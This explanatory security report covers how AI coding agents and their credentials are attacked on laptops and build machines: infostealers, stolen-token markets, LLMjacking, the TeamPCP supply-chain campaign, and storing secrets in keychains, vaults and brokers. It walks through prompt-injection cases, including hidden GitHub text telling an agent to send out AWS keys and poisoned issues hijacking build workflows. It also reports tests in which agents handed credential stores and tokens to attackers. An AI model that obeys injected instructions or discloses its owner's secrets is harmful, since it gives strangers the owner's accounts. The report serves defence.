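# Securing the Devices and Credentials Used to Deploy AI Agents

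## What an agent on a device can reach, and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent runs commands, edits files and calls online services, then uses the results to choose its next action. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by three properties that a security team can look for: it reaches a language model, it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and it has tools, such as a command line or a browser, that act on its surroundings. Both a commercial product and a home-made script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition.

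Some agents run on their provider's servers. Others run on laptops, on an organisation's own servers, and on the build machines that compile and test its software. A local agent usually works under the account of whoever started it, with that person's files and logins, so an attacker who influences the agent can do some of what that person can do at work. Companies have protected laptops and passwords for decades. The newer problem is that an agent may choose its next command based on a web page it has just opened.

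### How common local agents are

Surveys and device measurements both show that coding agents are common among developers, but they differ on how common. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, found that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used a coding agent at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% did so daily. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, alone reached 39%, up from 18% in January. The 90% also counts use of agents that run in the cloud and not on the developer's laptop.

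Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) uses a different measure, active users across the corporate customers that buy its data-security software. Among developers at those companies, the share using an AI coding assistant rose from 49.5% in December 2025 to 60.5% in May 2026, then slipped to 55.5% in June. This is probably the better figure for what runs on company machines, though it covers only firms that buy such software. AI use is also spreading beyond programmers. The number of people using the Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot desktop applications at these companies grew 43.2% between January and June, entirely because Claude Desktop grew more than thirteenfold from a small base while the other two shrank.

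Employers often do not know about these programs. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reported that a Fortune 500 customer of the security company CrowdStrike turned on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents on its devices, of which it had approved 300. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning tools used without the IT department's approval. This is one company, whose case CrowdStrike used to open a product launch, so it illustrates the gap but is a poor guide to its usual size.

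### One task on one laptop

Suppose a developer works on a managed device, a laptop whose settings and security software the employer controls. Mobile device management (MDM) software pushes settings and programs to the laptop. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on it, such as which processes start and where they connect, and flags or stops what looks malicious. The developer has installed Claude Code, which can reach three credentials: a login to the model provider, a token that can push changes to the company's code on a hosting service such as GitHub, and a key to the company's cloud account. The token is in an environment variable, a named value that programs inherit from the terminal that starts them. The cloud key is in a file in the developer's home folder.

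When the developer types a request to fix the failing tests, it goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The model runs on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that supplies the tools and manages the model's input.

Before the model receives anything, the harness gathers its settings and instructions. Settings come in layers, and the layer an employer manages overrides the project's and the user's. The instructions include CLAUDE.md, a file of standing rules that people write for a project, and a memory file of notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory file. These stored instructions, memories and settings make up the agent state, and whoever edits them changes what the agent does both now and in later sessions.

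The harness also loads extensions. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. A local one runs as a separate process on the laptop, with the developer's permissions. A hook is a fixed point in the loop where the harness runs an outside program, for example before each command. In Anthropic's glossary, a plugin bundles several such parts into one installable unit, often with skills, which are files of packaged instructions. More broadly, a plugin is any add-on for an agent or its editor. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) found at least one MCP server on the machines of 50.8% of developers, and 43% ran two or more AI coding tools. Snyk sells scanning for this kind of software, and its sample included early adopters of its own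 product, so the figures for a typical company may be lower.

The harness sends the request, the instructions and a list of available tools to the model. The model replies with a proposed command, such as one to run the test suite. The harness checks the command against its permission rules, runs any hook that applies, and either asks the developer or goes ahead. Recent versions of Claude Code usually start in "auto" mode, in which a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. If the command passes, the harness starts it as a process under the developer's account. The output returns to the model as text, the model proposes the next step, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a similar loop at the centre of Codex, a rival to Claude Code.

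The harness performs every check in this cycle except the optional sandbox, which is an operating-system boundary around the commands. The operating system treats the process as the developer's and applies the developer's rights, so the agent can run "any command you could run", according to Anthropic's documentation. The test suite can read the token in the environment variable because it inherits that variable, and it can open the cloud key file because the developer can. Neither the test suite nor the agent has to bypass a security control to do this.

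Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, a Microsoft post announcing agent features in Defender, describes the same inheritance in the cloud. In its example, a ChatGPT desktop application has no cloud permissions of its own, but it runs on a device whose user has an Amazon cloud account. Through that account it can reach stored files, virtual machines and an encryption key. An agent's reach therefore depends on the account it runs under, and an attacker could gain far more from one installation than from an identical one on the next desk.

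### The credentials within reach

An API key is a string that a service issues to an account or a program, and it commonly works until someone revokes it. A session token, often stored as a browser cookie, shows that a user has already logged in, so anyone who presents it can skip the password and any second factor. An access token permits particular actions for a limited time, often about an hour. A refresh token lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Access and refresh tokens usually come from OAuth, the protocol behind the "allow" button that lets one program use another service on a person's behalf.

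In the example, the provider login consists of an access token and a refresh token that renews it, while the code-hosting token and the cloud key both behave like API keys. A stolen access token works for about an hour, but a thief who copies the refresh token can use it to get new access tokens until the provider or the developer revokes it.

In their ordinary form, these are all bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof. Stealing one of Amazon's cloud keys has the same effect, even though the client signs each request with the secret instead of sending it, because anyone with a copy can sign requests too. In the 2025 breach of Drift, an AI chat tool owned by Salesloft, attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift and used them to pull data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit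 employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026).

Anthropic documents that Claude Code stores its login in the encrypted Keychain on a Mac, and on Linux in a file that only the user's own account may read. *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*, a blog post from SecretSpec, a tool for managing secrets, reports that after several MCP servers were connected, the Linux file also held their access tokens, unencrypted. The file permission keeps out other users of the machine, but not programs that the developer runs, which include the agent, its commands and its local MCP servers. Claude Code also writes each message, command and result to a plain text log in the home folder, so a key that a command printed can remain there after the developer has forgotten it.

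### Copying, altering and steering

An attacker who wants what this laptop can reach has three ways to get it.

The simplest attack is to copy the credential. Malware called an infostealer, or a malicious script inside a software package, reads the key file and sends it to the attacker. The attacker can then use the credential from another computer and no longer needs the laptop or the agent.

An attack that alters the agent's software or state stays on the device. Columbus describes a case that CrowdStrike staged, in which Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository. The plugin registered a local MCP server that stole credentials every time the agent used a tool. Nobody had manipulated the model, and a filter that read only prompts would have found nothing wrong. Changes to the agent's state can be harder to notice. Canale and Soulis point out that a single environment variable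 can change where most agents send their model requests, so an attacker who sets it can route the developer's prompts and code through a server they choose.

In steering, or prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or a bug report, and the agent follows them without any change to its software, settings or credentials. In another CrowdStrike demonstration, an engineer's agent followed a link to a GitHub discussion that contained hidden instructions to load a skill and send out the engineer's Amazon credentials. CrowdStrike's software blocked the transfer. Both were a vendor's own demonstrations under controlled conditions, so they show that these attacks are possible but provide little evidence of how often a defender would catch them.

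Researchers often sort the attacks differently. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, groups them by the attacker's position: outside the system, at the user's input, or inside with access to components such as memory. This grouping helps identify who could mount an attack, but it can mislead someone choosing a defence. For instance, its tool poisoning category includes both hidden instructions in a tool's description, which steer the model, and malicious code in the tool itself, which would work with no model present. Snyk found 392 confirmed injections in tool descriptions in the environments it scanned, and checking the tools' code would not be enough to find them.

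### The confused deputy

Steering is an instance of a problem older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system gave the compiler special permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and supplied that. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

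The user had no right to write to the billing records, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user running it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped, because users had good reasons to write into other directories and the list of sensitive files kept growing. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would not have had one to give.

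A coding agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the developer's authority over the code and the cloud account, and text hidden in a stranger's bug report can get it to use that authority for the stranger, who has none.

The agent's case is worse than the compiler's, because the compiler received the file name as a separate input, and a better system could have tracked where it came from. A language model receives all its input as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such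 separation, because it only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw.

Training a model to prefer its user's instructions, marking outside text as data, and scanning for suspicious content all lower the odds of a successful injection. Claude Code's auto mode belongs in this group because its reviewer is also a model. David C advises putting the main effort into limits that do not depend on a model's judgement, and assuming that whoever controls the text can do anything the agent's tools can do. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. On the example laptop, an agent that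 opened a public bug report would lose the cloud key and the right to push code. The rule is sound, but a coding agent that followed it strictly would have little authority left for the work developers want from it, because it reads outside text all day in documentation, packages and error reports.

The defences against the three attacks overlap only in part:

| Defence | Copying the credential | Altering software or state | Steering an intact agent |
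|---|---|---|---|
| Token binding (ties a token to a cryptographic key) | Makes a copied token useless without the key | No help: the code runs where the key is | No help |
| Credential broker (holds the secret and uses it for the agent) | Leaves the agent no secret to lose | Protects the secret, not its use | Protects the secret, not its use |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
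| Checks on plugins, locked settings | Helps if a plugin is the thief | Main defence | Little help |
| Sandbox (limits files and network addresses) | Blocks theft by programs inside it | Helps if the altered part runs inside it | Limits what commands can reach |
| Monitoring by EDR and service logs | Can catch the theft or the later use | Can catch unusual processes | Hard: the actions come from the usual program and account |

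Token binding is the clearest example of why the columns need separate treatment. A steered agent makes its requests from the right laptop, through genuine software, with a valid token and the matching key, so the cloud service has no reason to refuse them.

A single intrusion can also move from one column to the next. The attack that CrowdStrike staged through GitHub began by steering the agent and would have ended by copying Amazon credentials from the engineer's machine. The attacker could then have used them from anywhere without the agent. A broker could have prevented the copying even after the model had followed the hidden text, because the agent would have had no credentials to send.

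## How credentials are stolen from devices that run agents

An attacker can get the credentials on the example laptop without steering the agent or changing its software. Criminals have for years used malware called infostealers to copy passwords and login cookies from personal computers. An agent keeps its keys and tokens under the same user account, so infostealers can copy those too.

### From infection to the sale of logs

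An infostealer usually arrives with something the owner chose to install. Okta, the identity software company, describes an infected Windows computer whose owner had downloaded a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV. Other criminals target people who use agents. Within 24 hours of Anthropic exposing some of Claude Code's source code through a packaging error, they had put up GitHub repositories offering the "leaked" program, according to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*. The downloads contained Vidar, an infostealer, and GhostSocks, which lets an attacker send traffic through the victim's computer.

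Once it runs, the malware can open whatever the owner can open. Browsers encrypt saved passwords and cookies but must decrypt them when the owner visits a site, and malware running under the same account can often get them decrypted in the same way. In 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which is meant to let only Chrome decrypt its own data, but infostealer developers soon found ways around it. The malware also copies files whose extension or folder suggests they contain secrets. It packs everything it collects from a machine into a folder, which criminals call a log, and uploads it.

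Sellers offer logs on forums and on the messaging service Telegram, and give some away to attract subscribers. Buyers usually search the logs with programs that pick out the tokens for a chosen service, including some programs made only for AI services. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who supply "checkers" that test whether a token still works.

One shop sells each log with an AI-written profile of the computer's owner. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, found the shop, and Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026) gives some of its prices, which start at $0.25. The log from a computer that was probably on the front desk of a Canadian eye clinic, with 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies, cost $10, and one from a defence contractor's household cost $9. At these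 prices a buyer needs only an occasional useful account to make a profit. Hudson Rock matched some of the logs to infections from the previous 24 hours, but it did not verify the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of logs, or confirm that anyone had bought one. An access token that lasts an hour will have expired by the time a log is a day old, but a refresh token or an API key can still work.

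### Why a copied session skips the login

When someone logs in to a website, the server checks the password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone. It then gives the browser a session token, typically a long random string, and records which account the token belongs to. The browser sends the token with every later request, and the server treats the request as the account owner's without checking the password or second factor again. A thief who loads the token into another browser is already logged in as the owner, so even phishing-resistant login methods such as passkeys do not help.

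Some services instead use a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement of who the holder is and what the holder may do, usually with an expiry time. Any of the service's servers can check the signature without consulting a central record, but a service that keeps no list of cancelled tokens has to wait for a stolen one to expire. Okta found that most of the JWTs it examined lasted between a few minutes and an hour. The browser renews them with a refresh token. Websites commonly mark the refresh token's cookie so that scripts on a web page cannot read it, but the mark does not stop malware that reads the browser's storage directly.

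Services look for signs of a copied session, such as a user who appears in two distant countries within an hour. Thieves evade these checks with "anti-detect" browsers, which load stolen session data and disguise the thief's computer, and with proxies that supply a plausible location. A rule that accepts requests only from a company's own network addresses is harder to get around, though software like GhostSocks may give the thief one of those addresses. Token binding is a more direct remedy, but few websites support it yet.

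### What one dump contained

Okta measured what thieves collect by searching a batch of logs that a seller released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The logs totaled 7 gigabytes and came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta used its own text patterns and TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds secrets. For login cookies, it counted the distinct tokens, those that had not passed their expiry date on the day of the release, and the machines they came from.

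| Provider | Machines | Distinct tokens | Unexpired on 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 |
| Amazon | 245 | 349 | 254 |
| Gamma | 154 | 160 | 131 |
| Notion | 86 | 90 | 79 |
| Character.ai | 34 | 38 | 31 |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 16 |
| Poe | 26 | 28 | 25 |
| Pika | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The Google, Microsoft and Amazon rows do not measure AI use, because each company has one sign-in for all its services. The same Google token covers Gmail and the Gemini chatbot, so it shows only that the owner had a Google account. Okta nevertheless concludes that AI-related session tokens turned up on most of the infected machines, which the table supports only if every Google sign-in counts as AI-related. Anthropic's tokens came from about 7% of the machines. Adding the six smaller services brings the total to at most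 13%, since some machines may be counted more than once.

OpenAI is missing from the table because Okta counted OpenAI's tokens separately. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them OpenAI's, but did not report how many machines held them. The share of machines with a login to a dedicated AI service is therefore at least 7% and could be much higher.

29% of Anthropic's tokens were unexpired, compared with 94% of Google's. Okta does not explain the gap, which may be due to shorter sessions at Anthropic. Some unexpired tokens may have stopped working because their owners logged out or the provider cancelled them, and Okta does not report testing any. The 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens are therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of Anthropic sessions in those cookies that a buyer could have used that day.

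The API keys are firmer evidence. TruffleHog found 24 that were still valid, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq (which runs other companies' models on its own chips) and OpenRouter (which passes requests on to many providers). That is one key for every 245 machines. A dump from developers' laptops would probably contain far more, because this sample came from whoever happened to install infected software, and most people never create an API key. The seller may also have held back the most valuable logs, since these were free samples. Okta has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product that detects stolen sessions, but its counts are simple and anyone with the dump could repeat them.

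A stolen token can still be useful to a thief after it is cancelled, because it may contain personal data. Of the 44,791 distinct JWTs in the dump, most of them unrelated to AI, 17.7% contained a readable name, phone number or email address. A thief can use these details to write the owner a convincing message about a service they use.

### The theft of an agent's own files

In February 2026 Hudson Rock reported an infection in which malware had copied the files of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025 and is a personal assistant that people connect to their email, calendars and other accounts. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar. It copied the folder where OpenClaw keeps its settings during a general sweep for sensitive file types and folder names, and had no component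 written for OpenClaw.

One of the stolen files held the gateway token. OpenClaw's gateway receives requests from the user's own apps and passes them to the agent, and the token shows that a request comes from an approved app. A thief with the token can give the agent orders if they can reach the gateway over the network. A home router would normally prevent that, but the security company SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. A thief with the token for one of these installations doesn't need to steal anything else, because the agent already has access to the owner's accounts.

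Another file contained the device's private key, which OpenClaw uses to pair with other devices and to sign messages. A thief who has the key can sign messages as the victim's device. Hudson Rock thinks this could get past OpenClaw's checks for trusted devices and give access to encrypted logs or connected cloud services, though it did not demonstrate either. The malware copied the key from an ordinary file, so the key lost its intended advantage over a password, which is that it never leaves the device.

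The malware also took soul.md, the file of plain-language rules for how the agent should behave. The file would help someone plan a prompt injection against the agent because it shows what the agent will do without asking, though it doesn't give access to any account. This one told the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. The malware took the agent's memory files too. Hudson Rock expects that they held daily notes, private messages and calendar entries, but it inferred this from the agent's instructions, so the actual contents may have been less revealing.

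Hudson Rock called the case a milestone, which seems overstated because it involved one machine and a generic file sweep. Its prediction that malware developers would start to target agents deliberately has been more accurate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes infostealer operators who now target the configuration files of coding assistants, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. Okta also found that newer infostealers have search rules for keys in the format that Anthropic and OpenAI use, and for the folders where known AI tools keep their settings.

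### How one secret becomes several

An ordinary program can fetch a key from a vault and use it without recording it, but an agent's harness records nearly everything because the model needs its earlier messages and results to continue. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences as a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence.

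The developer with the example laptop might paste the cloud key into a message asking the agent to repair a failed deployment. This step is called introduction, when a reusable secret enters something the model reads. A secret can also enter through a source file, a prompt template or the configuration of an MCP server.

Copies of the key spread almost at once, though the developer may still think it is in one place. The message goes to the model provider, and the harness writes it to the session log in the home folder. The agent may put the key in a script, in the settings of an MCP server, or in its memory file. If the key is in the memory file, the harness sends it to the model again in every new session. If the script fails, the error message may repeat the key. If the developer then copies a command containing the key into a terminal and runs it by hand, the shell saves the command in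 its history file.

The trigger is whatever causes these copies to be disclosed or misused, such as a prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary mistake by the model. At the execution stage, someone uses the key's permissions to read, change or delete data or to run up computing charges. Persistence means the attacker can keep using the key elsewhere long after the agent's session has ended.

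An infostealer collects the copies of the secret directly from the disk, so it does not depend on the model doing anything wrong. Filters on what the model reads or writes therefore do little against it, unless they keep the secret from entering the conversation. Moving the original key file somewhere safer does not remove the copies, so the developer has to cancel the key.

Kenney and colleagues argue that good design can eliminate introduction and propagation. They tested a vault from their own company, Corvic AI, that keeps keys away from the agent. Their chain organises earlier research and does not measure how often each stage happens.

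Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets. It detected 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before, and found at least one in 4.61% of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned. Kenney and colleagues caution that this is a vendor's figure, that it depends on what the company's detectors count as a secret, and that it does not establish how many of the secrets worked. It also covers only published code, so it excludes copies in logs, memory files and shell history on private laptops. An agent can expose one of those secrets by writing it into a script and committing the script to a public repository.

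### Running AI models at the victim's expense

The simplest way to profit from a stolen AI key is to use it or sell access to it. Okta lists three recent cases: one organisation was billed nearly $1 million, a software architect was billed $25,000, and an organisation that tests AI models lost $600,000 in credits.

The last of these is METR, which evaluates what advanced AI models can do, but its case is a poor example of infostealer theft. METR (2026) says that the attacker found an agent METR had left reachable from outside, asked it for its API key, and used the key for three weeks. The $600,000 is what the credits would have cost, though METR had received them free from the model's developer. METR did not notice, partly because its normal work uses very large volumes of tokens and produces many odd errors. An organisation that runs many agents could easily miss a theft for the same reasons.

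Researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant, found some groups breaking into companies and others running services that pool and resell the stolen access. One such service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The average of almost two dollars a call suggests long requests to expensive models.

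Another group collected API keys from public GitHub repositories and tested each with a request too small to set off the owner's alerts. More often, the attackers got in with a general cloud credential. In several incidents, the victim's AI services were off until the attackers used stolen keys to turn them on. An attacker with the cloud key on the example laptop could run up such a bill even if the company had never bought a model from that cloud provider.

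Some buyers want the model access so they can attack other people. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a seller offering an autonomous hacking tool. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and a list of targets. The key's owner pays for the scans, and the requests reach the model provider under the owner's account. Mitchell, citing Google's findings, reports that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, and such demand may help explain the increase.

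### From one stolen credential to the next

Canceling a stolen key stops further charges, but a stolen credential that lets its holder change software can do more lasting damage. A group called TeamPCP built its operation around such credentials.

TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, appeared in late 2025. In March 2026 it claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used open-source projects, including Trivy, which scans software for security flaws, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers and so tends to hold keys for several of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP got in through tampered Python packages and malicious code contributions. It then planted a credential stealer in the projects. When other organisations ran the altered tools on their build machines, the stealer took Amazon cloud keys and GitHub tokens, which TeamPCP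 made money from through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

A thief who steals a token from one project's developers can publish a malicious version of that project. That version steals tokens from the developers who use it, some of whom maintain projects that the thief can then compromise in the same way. The group automated part of this with a self-copying program. Build machines routinely install new versions of their tools, so the thief doesn't need to trick a laptop owner with a fake game.

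By September TeamPCP was targeting AI tools more directly, collecting credentials for them and selling these to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. A newer stealer, Dustmaker, reads tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines, so keeping a token off the disk doesn't protect it there. The group uses these tokens to publish altered packages that pass automated trust checks. Dustmaker also hides files in the project folders that coding assistants read, and some of those files lead the assistant to run the attackers' scripts.

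Infobae's *Un analista de Google se infiltró en una gran banda de hackers* (2026) reports that the Australian Federal Police put the damage from TeamPCP at more than 1,000 organisations, over 500,000 exposed credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of stolen data. In late August, the police arrested two alleged members in Perth. By then, a Google analyst had spent months inside the group's chat and learned where it stored its stolen credentials. Google warned Amazon and Microsoft, which cancelled the credentials before the group could use them. Few victims will be protected this way. TeamPCP has also released its malware as open source, so Google expects other groups to copy its methods.

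## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

TeamPCP's stealer, like earlier infostealers, worked because usable keys were stored where an ordinary program could read them. Developers usually put them there themselves, since most tools look for a key in an environment variable or a settings file. GitGuardian notes in its 2026 report on leaked secrets that MCP server documentation often recommends writing credentials directly into a configuration file. The company also counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before.

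### Keys in variables and files

The test suite on the example laptop can read the code-hosting token because the harness passes on its environment variables unchanged. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an analysis of coding harnesses, attributes such exposure to harnesses that remove no variables before starting a command. Li et al. (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, add that environment variables put several services' secrets in one place and that reading them leaves no file-access record. EDR software that watches for programs opening a key file would therefore miss the theft.

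Reading a file does leave that record, but more people may be able to read the file than its owner expects. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that other users of a shared machine can read a file with loose permissions, and that backup software may copy it to cloud storage. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes an audit of nine machines on which a healthcare technology company ran OpenClaw agents. One agent's shell startup file, which sets variables whenever a terminal opens, held 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. On two machines, any account could read the settings file in which OpenClaw keeps its credentials. The audit found nothing serious on six of the nine machines. The company fixed the worst faults the same day. It saved backups, then tightened the permissions and deleted the keys from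 the startup files. Backups made before the deletion would still hold the keys, and Maiti does not mention replacing them.

Secrets also end up in files that developers don't think of as holding them. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, an application security company, found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. The files exposed 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, about 2% of the repositories that contained such a file. Scanners such as TruffleHog often missed these secrets because they look for known key formats, and a database password has no fixed format.

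Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the harness makes Git ignore the file when Claude creates it, so people must have created and uploaded these copies by hand. That explains only part of the problem, because Claude co-authored the change that touched the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. The ignore rule is also stored in the developer's own settings, so it does not follow the project to another machine.

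### Why an agent gives up what it can read

Stricter file permissions do not help when the agent is allowed to read the file. Whatever the model has read can turn up in anything it writes, including web forms, chat messages and code.

In *Phishing the agent*, an Okta study published in April, Kirk and Daly (2026) set up a mock website for a home-made pie business, with an inquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine details. They told an OpenClaw agent only to fill in the form, though the agent's standing instructions mentioned its credential management tool. The agent typed its whole credential store into the email field as a comma-separated list of addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens.

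The model in that test was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model built to work without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current commercial model would do the same. Kirk and Daly's tests with Anthropic's models are more useful. In one, they assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to give orders to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent agreed to display a refresh token in a terminal window, reasoning that this was safer than sending it through Telegram. After a restart it had no record of doing so, and when the attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop, it sent one with the token in view. In another test, an agent disclosed a Gmail refresh token on request and then warned its user to revoke it. Claude models also refused some requests and stayed wary for the rest of the conversation. A cautious model therefore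 makes a leak less likely, but an attacker can keep rephrasing the request and needs to succeed only once.

Agents can leak secrets even when no one is attacking them. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent reads a settings file for one job and still has the contents in its context when the next job begins. When asked to write down the database host and the API endpoint, the agent also copies the live credentials into the new document. In other tasks, the user asks to see everything in the project's configuration, and the agent displays the secrets too.

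### Secrets on build machines

Build machines are more exposed than laptops. An agent there often runs unattended, reads bug reports from strangers, and works in a job that has access to tokens for changing or publishing software.

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for penetration testing, examined this arrangement in the public code repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Novee presented the results at Black Hat in August 2026. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted GitHub issue could start an attack on workflows that ran in the vendors' default configurations. In Anthropic's case, the attacker could run code on the build machine and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. In Google's, the attacker could get around limits on commands and steal credentials. In OpenAI's, the attacker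 could change a file of instructions. Novee has a commercial interest in such findings, but the vendors' responses support them. All three released fixes, and Google gave its flaw 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

Meged's explanation matters more for defence than the individual flaws. He told Help Net Security, in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), that prompt injection only delivered the attack. The harness approved a command because it only read something, and a later step published the output by default. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they sent a secret to a public page. Anthropic patched each hole he reported, and each time he found another route. By the last round he was recovering secrets without connecting to his own server or leaving anything in the logs. Microsoft (2026) had separately reported in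 June that Claude Code's GitHub integration could expose a build job's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content.

A harness can block every route for leaking a secret only if its designers anticipate all of them, including combinations of individually harmless steps. If the secret is absent from the agent's process, files and model context, the agent can't leak it through any of those routes.

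### Where to keep a secret

The usual places to store a secret stop different attackers.

| Store | Other users of the machine | Thief with a copy of the disk or a backup | Infostealer under the owner's account | Steered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Stopped, if permissions are strict | Not stopped, unless the copy is encrypted | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Operating-system keychain | Stopped | Stopped | Slowed: a sweep of files finds only encrypted data | Stopped only where the owner must still approve |
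| Hardware-backed store | Stopped | Stopped | Cannot copy the key, can use it on the device | Cannot copy the key, can use it on the device |
| Remote vault that releases the secret | Stopped | Stopped, unless the vault login is on the disk | Not stopped if it finds the vault login | Not stopped |

A keychain encrypts its contents and can prompt the owner for approval before a program reads an item. Its weak point is that people tire of answering these prompts. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests, the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some items in the Mac's Keychain. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched a Wi-Fi password from it and sent the password to an attacker over Telegram. Kirk and Daly still recommend the Keychain, or the command-line tool of the password manager 1Password, over a settings file. This helps against malware that sweeps files, but their test shows that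 it does little against an agent that already has permission.

A hardware-backed store is a chip, or a protected part of one, that creates a private key and signs requests with it without releasing it. Malware on the laptop can request signatures but cannot copy the key, whereas it could copy the private key that OpenClaw kept in an ordinary file. The method works only with services that accept signatures. An ordinary API key has to leave the store because the service expects to receive the key itself. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents a separate hardware-held key for each service. A person would sign a mandate stating what the agent may do and approve individual actions, on another device if necessary. The paper offers this design as a starting point for a standard, so its value depends on services adopting it.

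A remote vault keeps secrets on a server, which checks each requester and can log each release. The requester needs a credential to log in to the vault, and that credential tends to end up in a file. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how programs on servers can avoid this. The platform gives each running program an identity document under a standard called SPIFFE, and recent versions of HashiCorp's Vault accept that document directly, so the agent needs no stored password for the vault. Once the vault has released a secret, however, the agent holds it as if it had read it from a file.

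### One request through a broker

A credential broker goes further than such a vault. It holds the secret, makes the authenticated request itself, and returns only the result.

Suppose the agent on the example laptop has fixed the failing tests and needs to open a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the company's code. The company has cancelled the old GitHub token and given a new one to the broker. The request goes through five steps.

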